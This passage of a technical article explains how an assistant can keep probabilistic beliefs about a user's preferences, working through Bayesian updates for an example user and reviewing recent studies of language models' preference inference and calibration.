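First, an encoder turns each of Mara's past choices into a Gaussian in a 64-dimensional space of preferences. It then multiplies these Gaussians into one, which gives more weight to the narrower ones. In one dimension, a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 and another with mean 0 and variance 4 combine into one with mean 0.8 and variance 0.8. The variance shrinks with every added choice, even when the choices contradict each other, so it can be misleading.

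Next, the method compares Mara's Gaussian with a small set of shared ones, which Lee and colleagues call preference bases. They used 8 or 12, depending on the dataset. Each base stands for a style and has its own scoring function. Training finds the styles, and the researchers labeled them afterwards with names such as "direct & structured". The comparison uses the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For these Gaussians, with D dimensions, means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

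W² = ( ‖μ_user − μ_base‖² + ‖σ_user − σ_base‖² ) / D

Third, the method turns the distances into weights that sum to one. Each weight is proportional to e^(−W²/τ), where the constant τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest base. If Mara is at a squared distance of 0.25 from one style and 2.25 from another, and τ is 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

The last step predicts her choice between two answers. Each style has its own score gap between the answers. The method takes the weighted mean m and the weighted variance v of these gaps, and computes

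P(she prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

Suppose the two styles have equal weight, and the first answer scores 4 points higher than the second on one style and ties with it on the other. The mean gap is 2 and the variance is 4, so the prediction is 78%. If the gap were 2 on both styles, the variance would be zero and the prediction 88%. Disagreement between the styles therefore moves the prediction towards 50%. During training, it also reduces how much the model learns from ambiguous comparisons.

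However, the variance in the last step measures disagreement among styles, not a lack of evidence about Mara. Her own spread, σ_user, affects the prediction only through the distances. If every base had the same spread, a larger σ_user would increase all the distances equally and leave the weights unchanged. Someone with only three recorded choices can therefore get a confident prediction if they all point to one style. One user in Lee and colleagues' case studies looks much like this, with three choices, one dominant style and a wide Gaussian. A designer who wants scarce evidence to lower the stated confidence should use σ_user directly in the prediction.

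The table shows how often each method picked the answer the user preferred, averaged over users from its training data and new users. PAL and LoRe store a fixed point estimate for each user. The users in PersonalLLM are synthetic, while TL;DR and PRISM contain real people's choices.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR, 150 choices per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
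| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

The method outperforms the others in every test, but only by one or two points for real people, compared with five for synthetic users. It also fits a new user faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has read that user's choices, while methods that fit weights by optimization take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

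Lee and colleagues measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It fell from 0.084 with the shared model to 0.027 on PRISM, and from 0.135 to 0.076 on TL;DR with 100 choices per training user. With 150 choices, it rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122. These results fit the idea that modeling uncertainty helps most when data are scarce.

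But the only baseline in the calibration test was the shared model, which doesn't personalize. The improvement could therefore come from knowing something about each user, from modeling uncertainty, or from both. A comparison with PAL and LoRe, which personalize but store no uncertainty, would have helped separate these explanations.

### Preferences with several peaks

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it represents a preference poorly when the likely values lie far apart. If Mara replies "ha" to a joke, she may enjoy jokes a lot, with a weight of +2, or find them grating, with a weight of −2. If the two are equally likely, the Gaussian with the same mean and spread peaks at zero, which makes indifference the most likely value even though the evidence almost rules it out. A mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one at each weight and each with a probability of 50%, keeps both possibilities, and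 one clear reaction from Mara would make it almost certain which is right.

The several peaks that researchers often credit variational methods with capturing usually belong to the population, not to each person. Variational preference learning and Variational Reward Factorization both store one Gaussian per person. Lee and colleagues use a mixture only as the prior, with one peak per shared style. When they replaced that prior with a single standard Gaussian, accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. This is decent evidence that people cluster into types, but the comparison doesn't test whether a mixture for each person would help.

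Such a mixture needs more parameters and more data than a single peak, and someone has to decide how many peaks to allow. It is worth using when the middle value would be the worst guess, as with jokes or swearing. For answer length, one peak is enough because a medium-length answer is usually tolerable.

### Preferences that depend on the context

The eight requests behind Beta(6, 4) may differ because of where Mara made them. If all five brief requests came from her phone and all three detailed ones from her desk, the system could keep a separate distribution for each. The phone would get Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 0.86, and the desk would get Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.20. The pooled estimate of 0.60 would be too low for the phone and too high for the desk.

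However, each distribution is then based on less evidence. If the system also split the requests by topic and time of day, most combinations would have no data. A common compromise is to start every new context with Mara's overall pattern, then adjust the estimate for that context as evidence from it arrives.

A language model that reads Mara's past conversations has to do this sorting itself. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten models do this, using 756 invented histories of eight conversations each. In one history, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and computational methods when it is Dr. Park. The model had to work out which preference applied to a new request.

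The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recovered 65% of the details of the right preference, and only 49% of the details it proposed were correct. When Kim and colleagues gave it only the conversations that shared the relevant preference, those figures rose to 85% and 70%, so much of the difficulty was in picking the right conversations. In 86% of 50 poor answers, DeepSeek-R1 had used a preference from the wrong context.

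Surprisingly, most models did better when the user's preference had changed over time than when it differed between contexts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models relying on the latest conversations, where the new preference appeared. That approach would fail with Mara whenever she moved from her phone to her desk.

The models in this test date from 2023 to early 2025. A language model wrote the histories, with exactly one relevant circumstance per conversation, and real histories are messier. Newer models may sort them better, but the much more recent models that Lu and colleagues tested still applied a stored preference in situations that ruled it out. Recording the context along with the preference is safer than relying on the model to reconstruct it.

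### Weighted hypotheses in plain language

In all the numerical formats, a person or a training process must fix the dimensions in advance. A language model can instead write down hypotheses about what a user wants, such as "wants concrete steps when the question is about code", and give each a weight.

In *HyperTrace*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) built such a system with five working hypotheses per user. When the user picks one of several candidate answers, a language model scores every candidate under each hypothesis. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into the probability each hypothesis assigned to the user's choice, and hypotheses that predicted the choice well gain weight. The system also rewrites hypotheses, merges near-duplicates and adds new ones. At the end of a session, it stores the hypotheses under topic labels, and it retrieves the five most relevant at the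 start of the next session.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from PRISM and 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, it predicted 61% of choices on PRISM, against 54% for the best alternative, which kept a running summary of the user's preferences. On PersonaMem-v2, it predicted 38%, against 30%. The PRISM figure is not comparable with the 61.8% from Lee and colleagues, whose test always offered just two answers, the ones the user had rated highest and lowest.

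The researchers also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time. Removing topic labels lowered accuracy on PRISM from 61% to 56%. Removing the filter that skips turns with no information about preferences, such as greetings, lowered it to 51%. The filter had skipped 49% of turns. By this measure, about half of what people type to an assistant is not evidence about their preferences, and treating it as evidence makes the user model less accurate.

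A person can read and correct these hypotheses, unlike a 64-dimensional Gaussian. But their weights are less trustworthy as probabilities, because they depend on a language model's guess about how much someone with a given taste would like an answer. A rewritten hypothesis can also keep the weight given to its old wording. Shen and colleagues treat the weights as a ranking and did not test whether they are calibrated. The system condenses its hypotheses into a written profile for the model that answers, so the uncertainty reaches that model only if the profile includes it.

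The method also needs users to choose between candidate answers, which Mara rarely does. It can't yet learn from a remark like "shorter, please". Storing hypotheses in plain language can also reveal information a user wants forgotten. One simulated user wanted the system to forget an interest in African literary classics. The system correctly recorded that it should not assume that interest, but it also stored related hypotheses about postcolonial literature, which ended up in the profile.

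Running it with GPT-5 cost about 2.8 cents per turn. A cheaper mix of models cost 1.3 cents and reached 59% on PRISM. These costs are affordable for a tutor or a personal assistant but expensive for a recommender with millions of users.

### Preferences that don't exist yet

Mara may have no preference to represent until she has to choose, which is an objection to every format so far. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) makes this argument about shopping. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots can state a budget, but has no view on tread depth and may not know that it matters.

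One paper sorts the features of a product by what a person needs to form a view on them. For some features, a question is enough. For others, people need an explanation, or they need examples because they only know what they like when they see it. In a study with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The features they needed help with differed from person to person.

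The study counted any written answer as a preference. It shows that people can answer after some help, but not that they would give the same answer a week later or after seeing other examples.

Saracay and colleagues also built COSHOP, a benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far. With a complete list of preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time. When it had to help the shopper form those preferences, the shopper picked the right item 28% of the time. None of the five models volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing the models' descriptions of example items with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%, so part of the failure came from telling the shopper too little.

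The simulation poses an easier problem for user models than the objection does. Each simulated shopper has a target item, whose features fix the shopper's "right" preferences before the conversation starts. The shopper is unaware of these preferences at first and discovers them one by one, and Saracay and colleagues assume that a preference never changes once formed. A belief distribution handles this case easily because there is a fact to be uncertain about. A person whose preference depends on which example came first is harder to represent.

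A belief distribution can include "no settled preference" as a hypothesis, provided that it implies predictions of its own. One such prediction is that Mara's choice will depend on how the assistant presents the options. Suppose the assistant initially assigns 60% to "brief", 20% to "detailed" and 20% to "no settled preference". Someone with a settled preference picks the matching answer 90% of the time, and someone without one picks whichever answer comes first 80% of the time. The assistant shows Mara a brief answer followed by a detailed one, then reverses the order for a similar question. She picks the first version both times. The probability of "no settled preference" rises from 20% to 64%, while "brief" falls to 27% and "detailed" to 9%.

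Without that third hypothesis, the two choices would have cancelled out, leaving "brief" at 75% and "detailed" at 25%, where they would have started. The system would have kept assuming that Mara probably likes brevity, when the best reading of her behavior is that she hasn't made up her mind.

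## Updating the model when the user gives evidence

When Mara twice picked whichever answer came first, Bayes' rule raised the probability that she had no settled preference. The same steps work for any short list of hypotheses. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to choose how probable each hypothesis was beforehand and how probable each one makes what the user then does. A language model can also revise its guesses about a user as it reads a conversation, without a written distribution. Two recent experiments measured how close these revisions come to the correct update.

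### The procedure

1. List the hypotheses and give each a prior probability.
2. For each hypothesis, state the likelihood of every choice the user could make.
3. When the user chooses, multiply each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of that choice.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products.
5. Predict the next choice by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their new probabilities.

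As a formula, the last step is

P(next choice) = sum over all H of P(H | evidence) × P(next choice | H)

A system that stores a single label skips the averaging and predicts from one hypothesis as if the others had a probability of zero.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the evidence should not matter as long as the preference stays the same. The procedure also assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new, so a system that counts one remark twice will become too certain.

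### Turning scores into likelihoods

Most systems get their likelihoods from the softmax formula. Each hypothesis gives every option a score u, and the probability that the user picks option i is

P(i) = e^(βuᵢ) / (e^(βu₁) + e^(βu₂) + … + e^(βuₙ))

With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap multiplied by β, or 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)).

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably people pick the option that scores higher. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always picking the highest-scoring one. The name is a little unfair to users, because a low β can reflect careless taps but can also mean that people care about something the scores leave out.

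β also controls how much the system learns from one choice. Suppose one hypothesis scores a brief answer one point above a detailed one, and a rival hypothesis scores it one point below. If Mara picks the brief answer, the odds between the two hypotheses shift by a factor of e^β. That is 1.3 when β is 0.25, 2.7 when β is 1, and 55 when β is 4. A designer who sets β too high will therefore build a system that feels sure of its user after a single tap.

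*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) sets β to infinity for a flight-booking game because its players mostly asked for the best flight. Every likelihood is then one or zero, so a single slip by the user permanently rules out the true hypothesis. A designer can estimate real users' reliability by showing them the same pair of answers twice. If they repeat their choice 82% of the time and their slips are independent, each choice matches their preference about 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

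### Mara's three choices

Suppose the assistant sometimes shows Mara two versions of an answer and lets her pick. It considers three hypotheses about her preference: "brief" (prior 0.40), "detailed" (prior 0.30) and "depends on the task", meaning brief at work and detailed at home (prior 0.30).

If Mara prefers brief answers, she picks the brief version 90% of the time, wherever she is. If she prefers detailed ones, she picks the brief version 20% of the time. If her preference depends on the task, she picks the brief version 80% of the time at work and 20% at home.

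She picks a brief answer at work. Multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice under it gives 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "brief", 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for "detailed" and 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "depends". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.66, gives updated probabilities of 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. She then picks another brief answer at work, and later a detailed one at home.

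| | Brief | Detailed | Depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *Likelihood of a brief choice at work* | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After one brief choice at work | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| After two | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| *Likelihood of a detailed choice at home* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After all three choices | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The two choices at work almost eliminate "detailed", but they hardly separate "brief" from "depends", because both hypotheses predict brief choices there. Each choice multiplies the odds of "brief" against "depends" by only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Even after ten brief choices at work, "depends" would have a probability of 19%. A single detailed choice at home would shift the odds toward "depends" by a factor of 8, and it would take about 18 more brief choices at work to cancel that shift.

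Even the slow drift towards "brief" comes from assuming that Mara would be slightly more consistent if she always preferred brevity. If the likelihood were 0.8 under both hypotheses, a thousand choices at work would leave their odds unchanged. A long record of choices at work can therefore contain almost no evidence about whether she always prefers brevity. By contrast, either choice at home would have been informative. After the two choices at work, a brief choice at home would have raised the probability of "brief" from 61% to 88%.

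If the system had stored "prefers brief answers" after the second choice, when that was the most likely hypothesis at 61%, it would have predicted a 90% chance that Mara wanted brevity at home. Averaging over all three hypotheses gives 63%, which is low enough to make the assistant more careful there. When Mara then chose the detailed answer at home, the system would have had two bad options. If it treated the choice as an exception, it would keep sending short answers to her home, where the full distribution now gives a 68% chance that she wants detail. If it changed the label to "prefers detailed answers", it would adopt the least likely of the three hypotheses and start writing long answers at work, where there is a 79% chance that she wants brevity.

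### Where the prior comes from

The priors in Mara's case are invented. A designer with existing users can count how many of them fit each hypothesis and use those proportions as a new user's priors. If the proportions had been 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, Mara's three choices would have changed them to 0.35, 0.02 and 0.63. "Depends" would still be the most probable hypothesis, though less clearly, so a few informative choices can outweigh a fairly lopsided prior, but not a prior of zero.

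To set a prior, the designer needs to know how requests vary from person to person, as well as the population average. Suppose 70% of all requests are for brief answers. This could mean that nearly everyone wants brevity about 70% of the time, which Beta(70, 30) would describe, or that 70% of people almost always want it and the rest almost never do, which is closer to Beta(0.7, 0.3). If a new user asks for detail three times in a row, the estimated chance that they will want brevity next time falls to 68% under the first prior and to 18% under the second.

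In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied that variation for a different preference: which chatbot people like best. They ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 when they computed the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, and 0.43 when they used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts scores a little after each comparison.

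The data support using the overall ranking as a weak prior for an individual, although the lower figure, taken at face value, would make it useless. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, but the average user made only about 59 comparisons, and some made as few as 25. Each model appeared in about six of an average user's comparisons. Rankings from so few votes are noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero even if everyone agrees, so the low figure doesn't show that people have almost nothing in common. Gârbacea and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 to the Bradley–Terry method being more sensitive to individual taste. It could equally be more sensitive to noise, since it can give an extreme score to a model that won all or lost all of its two or three comparisons. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement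 is due to noise.

A prior can also use what the system knows about the person. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings of the models from the topics and style of that user's messages. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers used the same users to select the prediction model, so the gain for new people is probably smaller.

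Population priors work best where tastes are similar. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 500 people about their taste in flights and found that most preferred cheap ones. For simulated users with the tastes these people reported, Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, picked the right flight out of three about 60% of the time. Across simulated users with every possible combination of tastes, it was right only 37% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy also fell as a user's tastes moved away from the ones it assumed. A prior that suits most people therefore does the most harm to unusual users, unless the system also learns from what they do.

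### How much each kind of evidence counts

Rare evidence can still be strong, because only the ratio between its likelihoods matters. For example, people rarely announce a general preference, but an announcement is strong evidence if people with the opposite preference would almost never make it. The likelihoods in this table are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds between "brief" and "detailed".

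| Evidence from Mara | Likelihood if "brief" | Likelihood if "detailed" | Ratio | New probability of "brief" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: "I always want the short version" | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% |
| Correction of a long reply: "shorter, please" | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Choice of the brief answer out of two | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Silence after a brief reply | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

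A user's statement about a lasting preference usually deserves the most weight, because it covers future occasions as well as the present one, but a system that treats it as a perfect guide to her choices will often be wrong. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, 500 people rated how much they cared about price, duration and other features, then chose among real sets of options. Their choices matched what their ratings implied only 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some of that mismatch probably comes from converting ratings on a five-point scale into a simple weighted sum, which may not be how people decide.

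A correction shows that Mara disliked one reply enough to say so. It is good evidence against a general preference for detailed replies. But if she made it at work, a preference that depends on the task predicts it about as well as a general preference for brief replies does, so the system should record where she made it.

How much a choice reveals about a user's preferences depends on the options. If two answers differ only in length, picking one reveals a preference about length. If one is also friendlier and better sourced, the choice could reflect any of those differences. Qiu and colleagues found that with highly informative sets of flights, an ideal Bayesian system became almost perfect after five choices, while untrained Gemma did no better than it did with uninformative sets.

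The words a user chooses when making a choice can show the reason for it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive one on offer. The traveller could have said "the expensive flight", so naming the airline suggests that they chose the flight for the airline. They may well prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same. A system that looks only at the choice would miss this and guess that the traveller likes JetBlue and may like expensive flights.

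Their model captures this by giving an utterance two possible sources:

P(words | preference) = α × P(words | aim of getting this flight) + (1 − α) × P(words | aim of describing the preference)

The constant α sets the degree to which people speak only to get the current flight. At α = 1, their words serve only to identify a flight. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of people playing the booking game, in which one player knew the preferences and the other had to learn them. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of an action.

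Silence is the weakest evidence in the table, since most people who find a reply slightly too short carry on without saying so. Nine independent silences would count as much as one choice, but silences are seldom independent. If Mara never gives feedback on anything, her ninth silence adds almost no evidence beyond her first.

### Models that stop learning after one choice

Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models follow the procedure without explicit instructions. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one to a simulated user, and then learns which one the user wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user's preference for each feature has one of five levels, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. That gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 users after excluding the one with no preferences.

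With so few possibilities, a computer can compute the update exactly. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant starts by assigning equal probability to each of the 624 possible users. After each choice, it eliminates the users who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining preferences. After every round, the researchers tested each assistant on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

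| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, and Gemma learned nothing. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, gaining 13 points. The 720 human participants, who served 48 of the simulated users, gained 8 points, more than most of the models but far less than the evidence allowed. In one example, most people defaulted to recommending the cheapest flight to a user who didn't care about price. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the same tendency in untrained models.

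The researchers tried several simple remedies. Asking the models to reason step by step made no meaningful difference, and neither did describing the flights in numbers. Gemma was no better after 30 rounds than after five. Giving an untrained model the Bayesian Assistant's own probabilities in words hardly improved its direct recommendations. This result matters especially to anyone who plans to store a distribution and paste it into a prompt, because the model had the right probabilities and still couldn't use them to choose well.

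### Training on educated guesses

Training helped much more. Qiu and colleagues created 6,240 example conversations and trained three small models on two versions of them. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
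|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These are accuracies after five rounds. Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses works better than training on the right answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. A likely reason is that the evidence in the first round can't reveal what the user wants, so a model trained on the true answer learns to commit to something it couldn't have known. The Bayesian Assistant's guess is always a reasonable conclusion from the evidence so far.

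The errors themselves don't explain the improvement. When the researchers replaced 40% of the true answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The teacher's prior also doesn't have to be exactly right. The trained model still reached 71% when the teacher started from Gemma's own assumptions about what people like, and 66% when the teacher started from the opposite assumptions.

Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. After training only on flights, Gemma chose the right hotel 66% of the time if it had learned from Bayesian guesses and 53% if it had learned from true answers, compared with 37% without training. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. The shopping task matters more for assistants because nobody can list everything a shopper might want and calculate the exact answer.

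The trained models also kept improving over the rounds with the 500 human users, though they did worse than with simulated users. They outperformed the Bayesian Assistant used to train them, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that language models handle noisy behavior better. But their Bayesian Assistant eliminates every preference that conflicts with a choice, which amounts to an infinite β, and real people are much less consistent than that. An explicit system with a realistic β would have been a fairer comparison.

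### What the trained models represent

Good recommendations don't prove that a model holds beliefs about its user and acts on them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the same trained models, mainly the Gemma versions. The model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers. When the Bayesian-trained model's recommendation differed, it usually leaned towards the Assistant's second choice.

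The researchers then trained linear probes to read the Assistant's belief distribution from the models' activations. The probes worked on both trained models from about the middle layers onwards, and better on the Bayesian-trained one. They recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the next experiment changed the model's beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 conversations with a strong preference on one feature, such as low prices, and blended that average into the activations of a new conversation. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The Bayesian-trained model scored 77% on this test, while the model trained on true answers scored 52%, which the researchers regard as close to chance. Random edits of the same size had almost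 no effect. The edit had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers to work, so the belief seems to be spread out and would be hard to correct by hand.

The last test measured how much information is lost between belief and recommendation. The researchers used an ordinary formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had found. This raised agreement with the Assistant by only 2 points for the Bayesian-trained model, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the model trained on true answers. The second model's beliefs therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. The Bayesian-trained model's recommendations used nearly all the information in its beliefs, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves.

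The two models assigned their chosen flight an average probability of 74% and 72%, while the Assistant assigned its own choice 46%. This gap can't establish that the models were overconfident, because the Assistant found the user's true choice 81% of the time, so its 46% was far too low as a forecast. The 46% comes from putting expected scores through the softmax formula with β set to 1, and a β of about 4 would have matched the models best. The Bayesian-trained Gemma was right about 76% of the time in the original study, close to its average probability of 74%. The other version was right only 61% of the time, compared with its average probability of 72%, so the evidence of overconfidence is stronger for that version.

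The variation in the probabilities is better evidence about uncertainty. The Bayesian-trained model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the Assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other model. But when the researchers made some of the user's choices random, the beliefs recovered by the probes stayed more certain than the Assistant's. The probes had been trained only on consistent users, so the error may come from the probes rather than the models.

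### Whether to write the distribution down

A designer can keep an explicit distribution and update it with code, or rely on a language model to do something similar as it reads. Results from models without Bayesian training weigh against the second approach. When Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculated the recommendation from those ratings, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%, even though the ratings came only from the models themselves. Using explicit ratings didn't help Qwen 2.5 7B, and it no longer helped Gemma after Bayesian training.

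*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between inferring what type of person a user is and using that to predict their preferences. Seven open models saw up to 50 film ratings from a person who belonged to one of four types, then had to identify the type and make a prediction about another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions didn't reliably improve to match. In a simpler test with coin flips, small models adjusted their estimates too little, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1, which suggests that models may become overconfident as they become more capable.

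Implicit updating may also get worse as a conversation gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs about an opponent with how Bayes' rule would update them. The updates roughly matched at first, but the match got worse over longer games. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that language models' predictions can change with the order of the examples, though order should not affect a Bayesian's predictions. The Gemma models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested didn't have this fault, but their conversations had only five rounds.

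All of these results come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest models Qiu and colleagues used were GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tsvilodub and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Samanta and colleagues used models with at most 70 billion. Current frontier models might learn a user's taste in flights without special training. The low scores are good evidence that a model can converse fluently without this ability, but we can't infer much from them about what the best models can do now.

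However, an explicit distribution has advantages that don't depend on the model's ability. It persists after the conversation ends, and a user or an engineer can read it, correct one number, and compare its predictions with what the user does next. Its main weakness is that someone has to list the hypotheses. Implicit updating needs no list, which is why the transfer from flights to shopping is important.

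The two approaches also combine well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that forecasts yes-or-no events, in which a language model estimates the likelihoods and code does the updating. It uses logarithms of the odds, so that multiplication becomes addition:

new log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T)

Each λ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Here α is a constant that a designer can set below one to give all the evidence less weight. In Mara's case, with α = 1, each brief choice at work adds 0.12 to the log-odds of "brief" against "depends", and a detailed choice at home subtracts 2.08.

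For an assistant, the language model would estimate, for example, how likely someone who prefers brief answers is to write a given remark. It can do this even for a remark like "shorter, please", which no fixed formula covers. The code would keep a running total for every possible preference, so that none is dropped. HyperTrace already divides the work in roughly this way when users choose between answers. The result can only be as good as the language model's likelihoods, and the same paper on forecasting warns that nothing guarantees they are correct. But a designer can log each estimate next to the remark that prompted it and find out which one caused an error.

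## How updating can produce false certainty, and how to prevent it

Bayes' rule guarantees only that the posterior follows from the prior and the likelihoods. If those are wrong, a system can apply the rule correctly and still become almost certain of something false about Mara. More evidence often makes this worse, because the system interprets each new choice using the same faulty assumption. Most remedies slow learning, so a designer has to decide how much speed to give up.

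### One clue counted five times

Suppose Mara asks for a summary in bullet points, and people who prefer brief answers are three times as likely to do this as people who prefer detailed ones. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, her request raises the probability that she prefers brief answers to 75%. But the assistant may store the request as a note, mention it in a summary of the conversation, and later copy that summary into her profile. If it ends up with five records of the request and treats them as independent evidence, the odds become 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

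Five real requests can lead to the same error if they share a cause. If Mara made all five while late for a train, they are good evidence that she was in a hurry, but hardly better evidence of her general taste than one request would be.

A designer can stop copies from counting by storing the original message's identifier with each piece of evidence and using each message once. Partial overlap is harder to handle. If n clues all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard correction raises each likelihood ratio to the power

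1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five clues and a correlation of 0.5, the power is 1/3 and the probability of "brief" is 86%. The correction is exact only for evidence that follows a bell curve, and someone has to estimate the correlation, probably from other users. When the shared cause is known, adding it as a hypothesis is better. If the list includes "in a hurry tonight", it can explain all five requests without implying anything about what the user will want tomorrow.

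Grouping evidence can also make a system underconfident. If the five clues were independent, a system that counted them as one would stay at 75% when it should be at 99.6%.

### Probabilities of zero

Suppose a designer decides that nobody wants detailed answers on a phone and sets the prior probability that a user wants them to 0. Evidence can't raise a probability of 0 or lower a probability of 1, so Mara could ask for detail on her phone every day for a year without changing it. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised avoiding probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths. He called this "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

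A model can recover from a wrong belief about a user even if it gave the correct hypothesis only a tiny prior probability. In Mara's earlier choices, picking a detailed answer at home was eight times as likely under "detailed" as under "brief". If "detailed" starts at one in a thousand against "brief", four such choices raise it to 80%. If it starts at one in a million, seven choices raise it to 68%. Reserving 0.1% of the probability for an unlikely hypothesis barely affects the forecasts, so this remedy has the smallest drawback.

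A hypothesis's probability can also become zero by accident. Software may round 0.4% down to 0%, or delete all but the five most likely hypotheses to save space. A computer that multiplies hundreds of small likelihoods eventually rounds the product to zero, but adding their logarithms instead avoids this. A likelihood of zero also reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero, as with the infinite β in the flight-booking game, so each hypothesis should give every choice at least a small probability.

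### The true description is not on the list

Suppose Mara picks the brief answer exactly half the time, but the system considers only two hypotheses: that she picks it 70% of the time, or 40% of the time. It starts with even odds and sees 100 choices, 50 of them brief. The odds in favor of 40% are then

(0.4⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰) / (0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) ≈ 794

so the system assigns about 99.9% to a hypothesis that is false.

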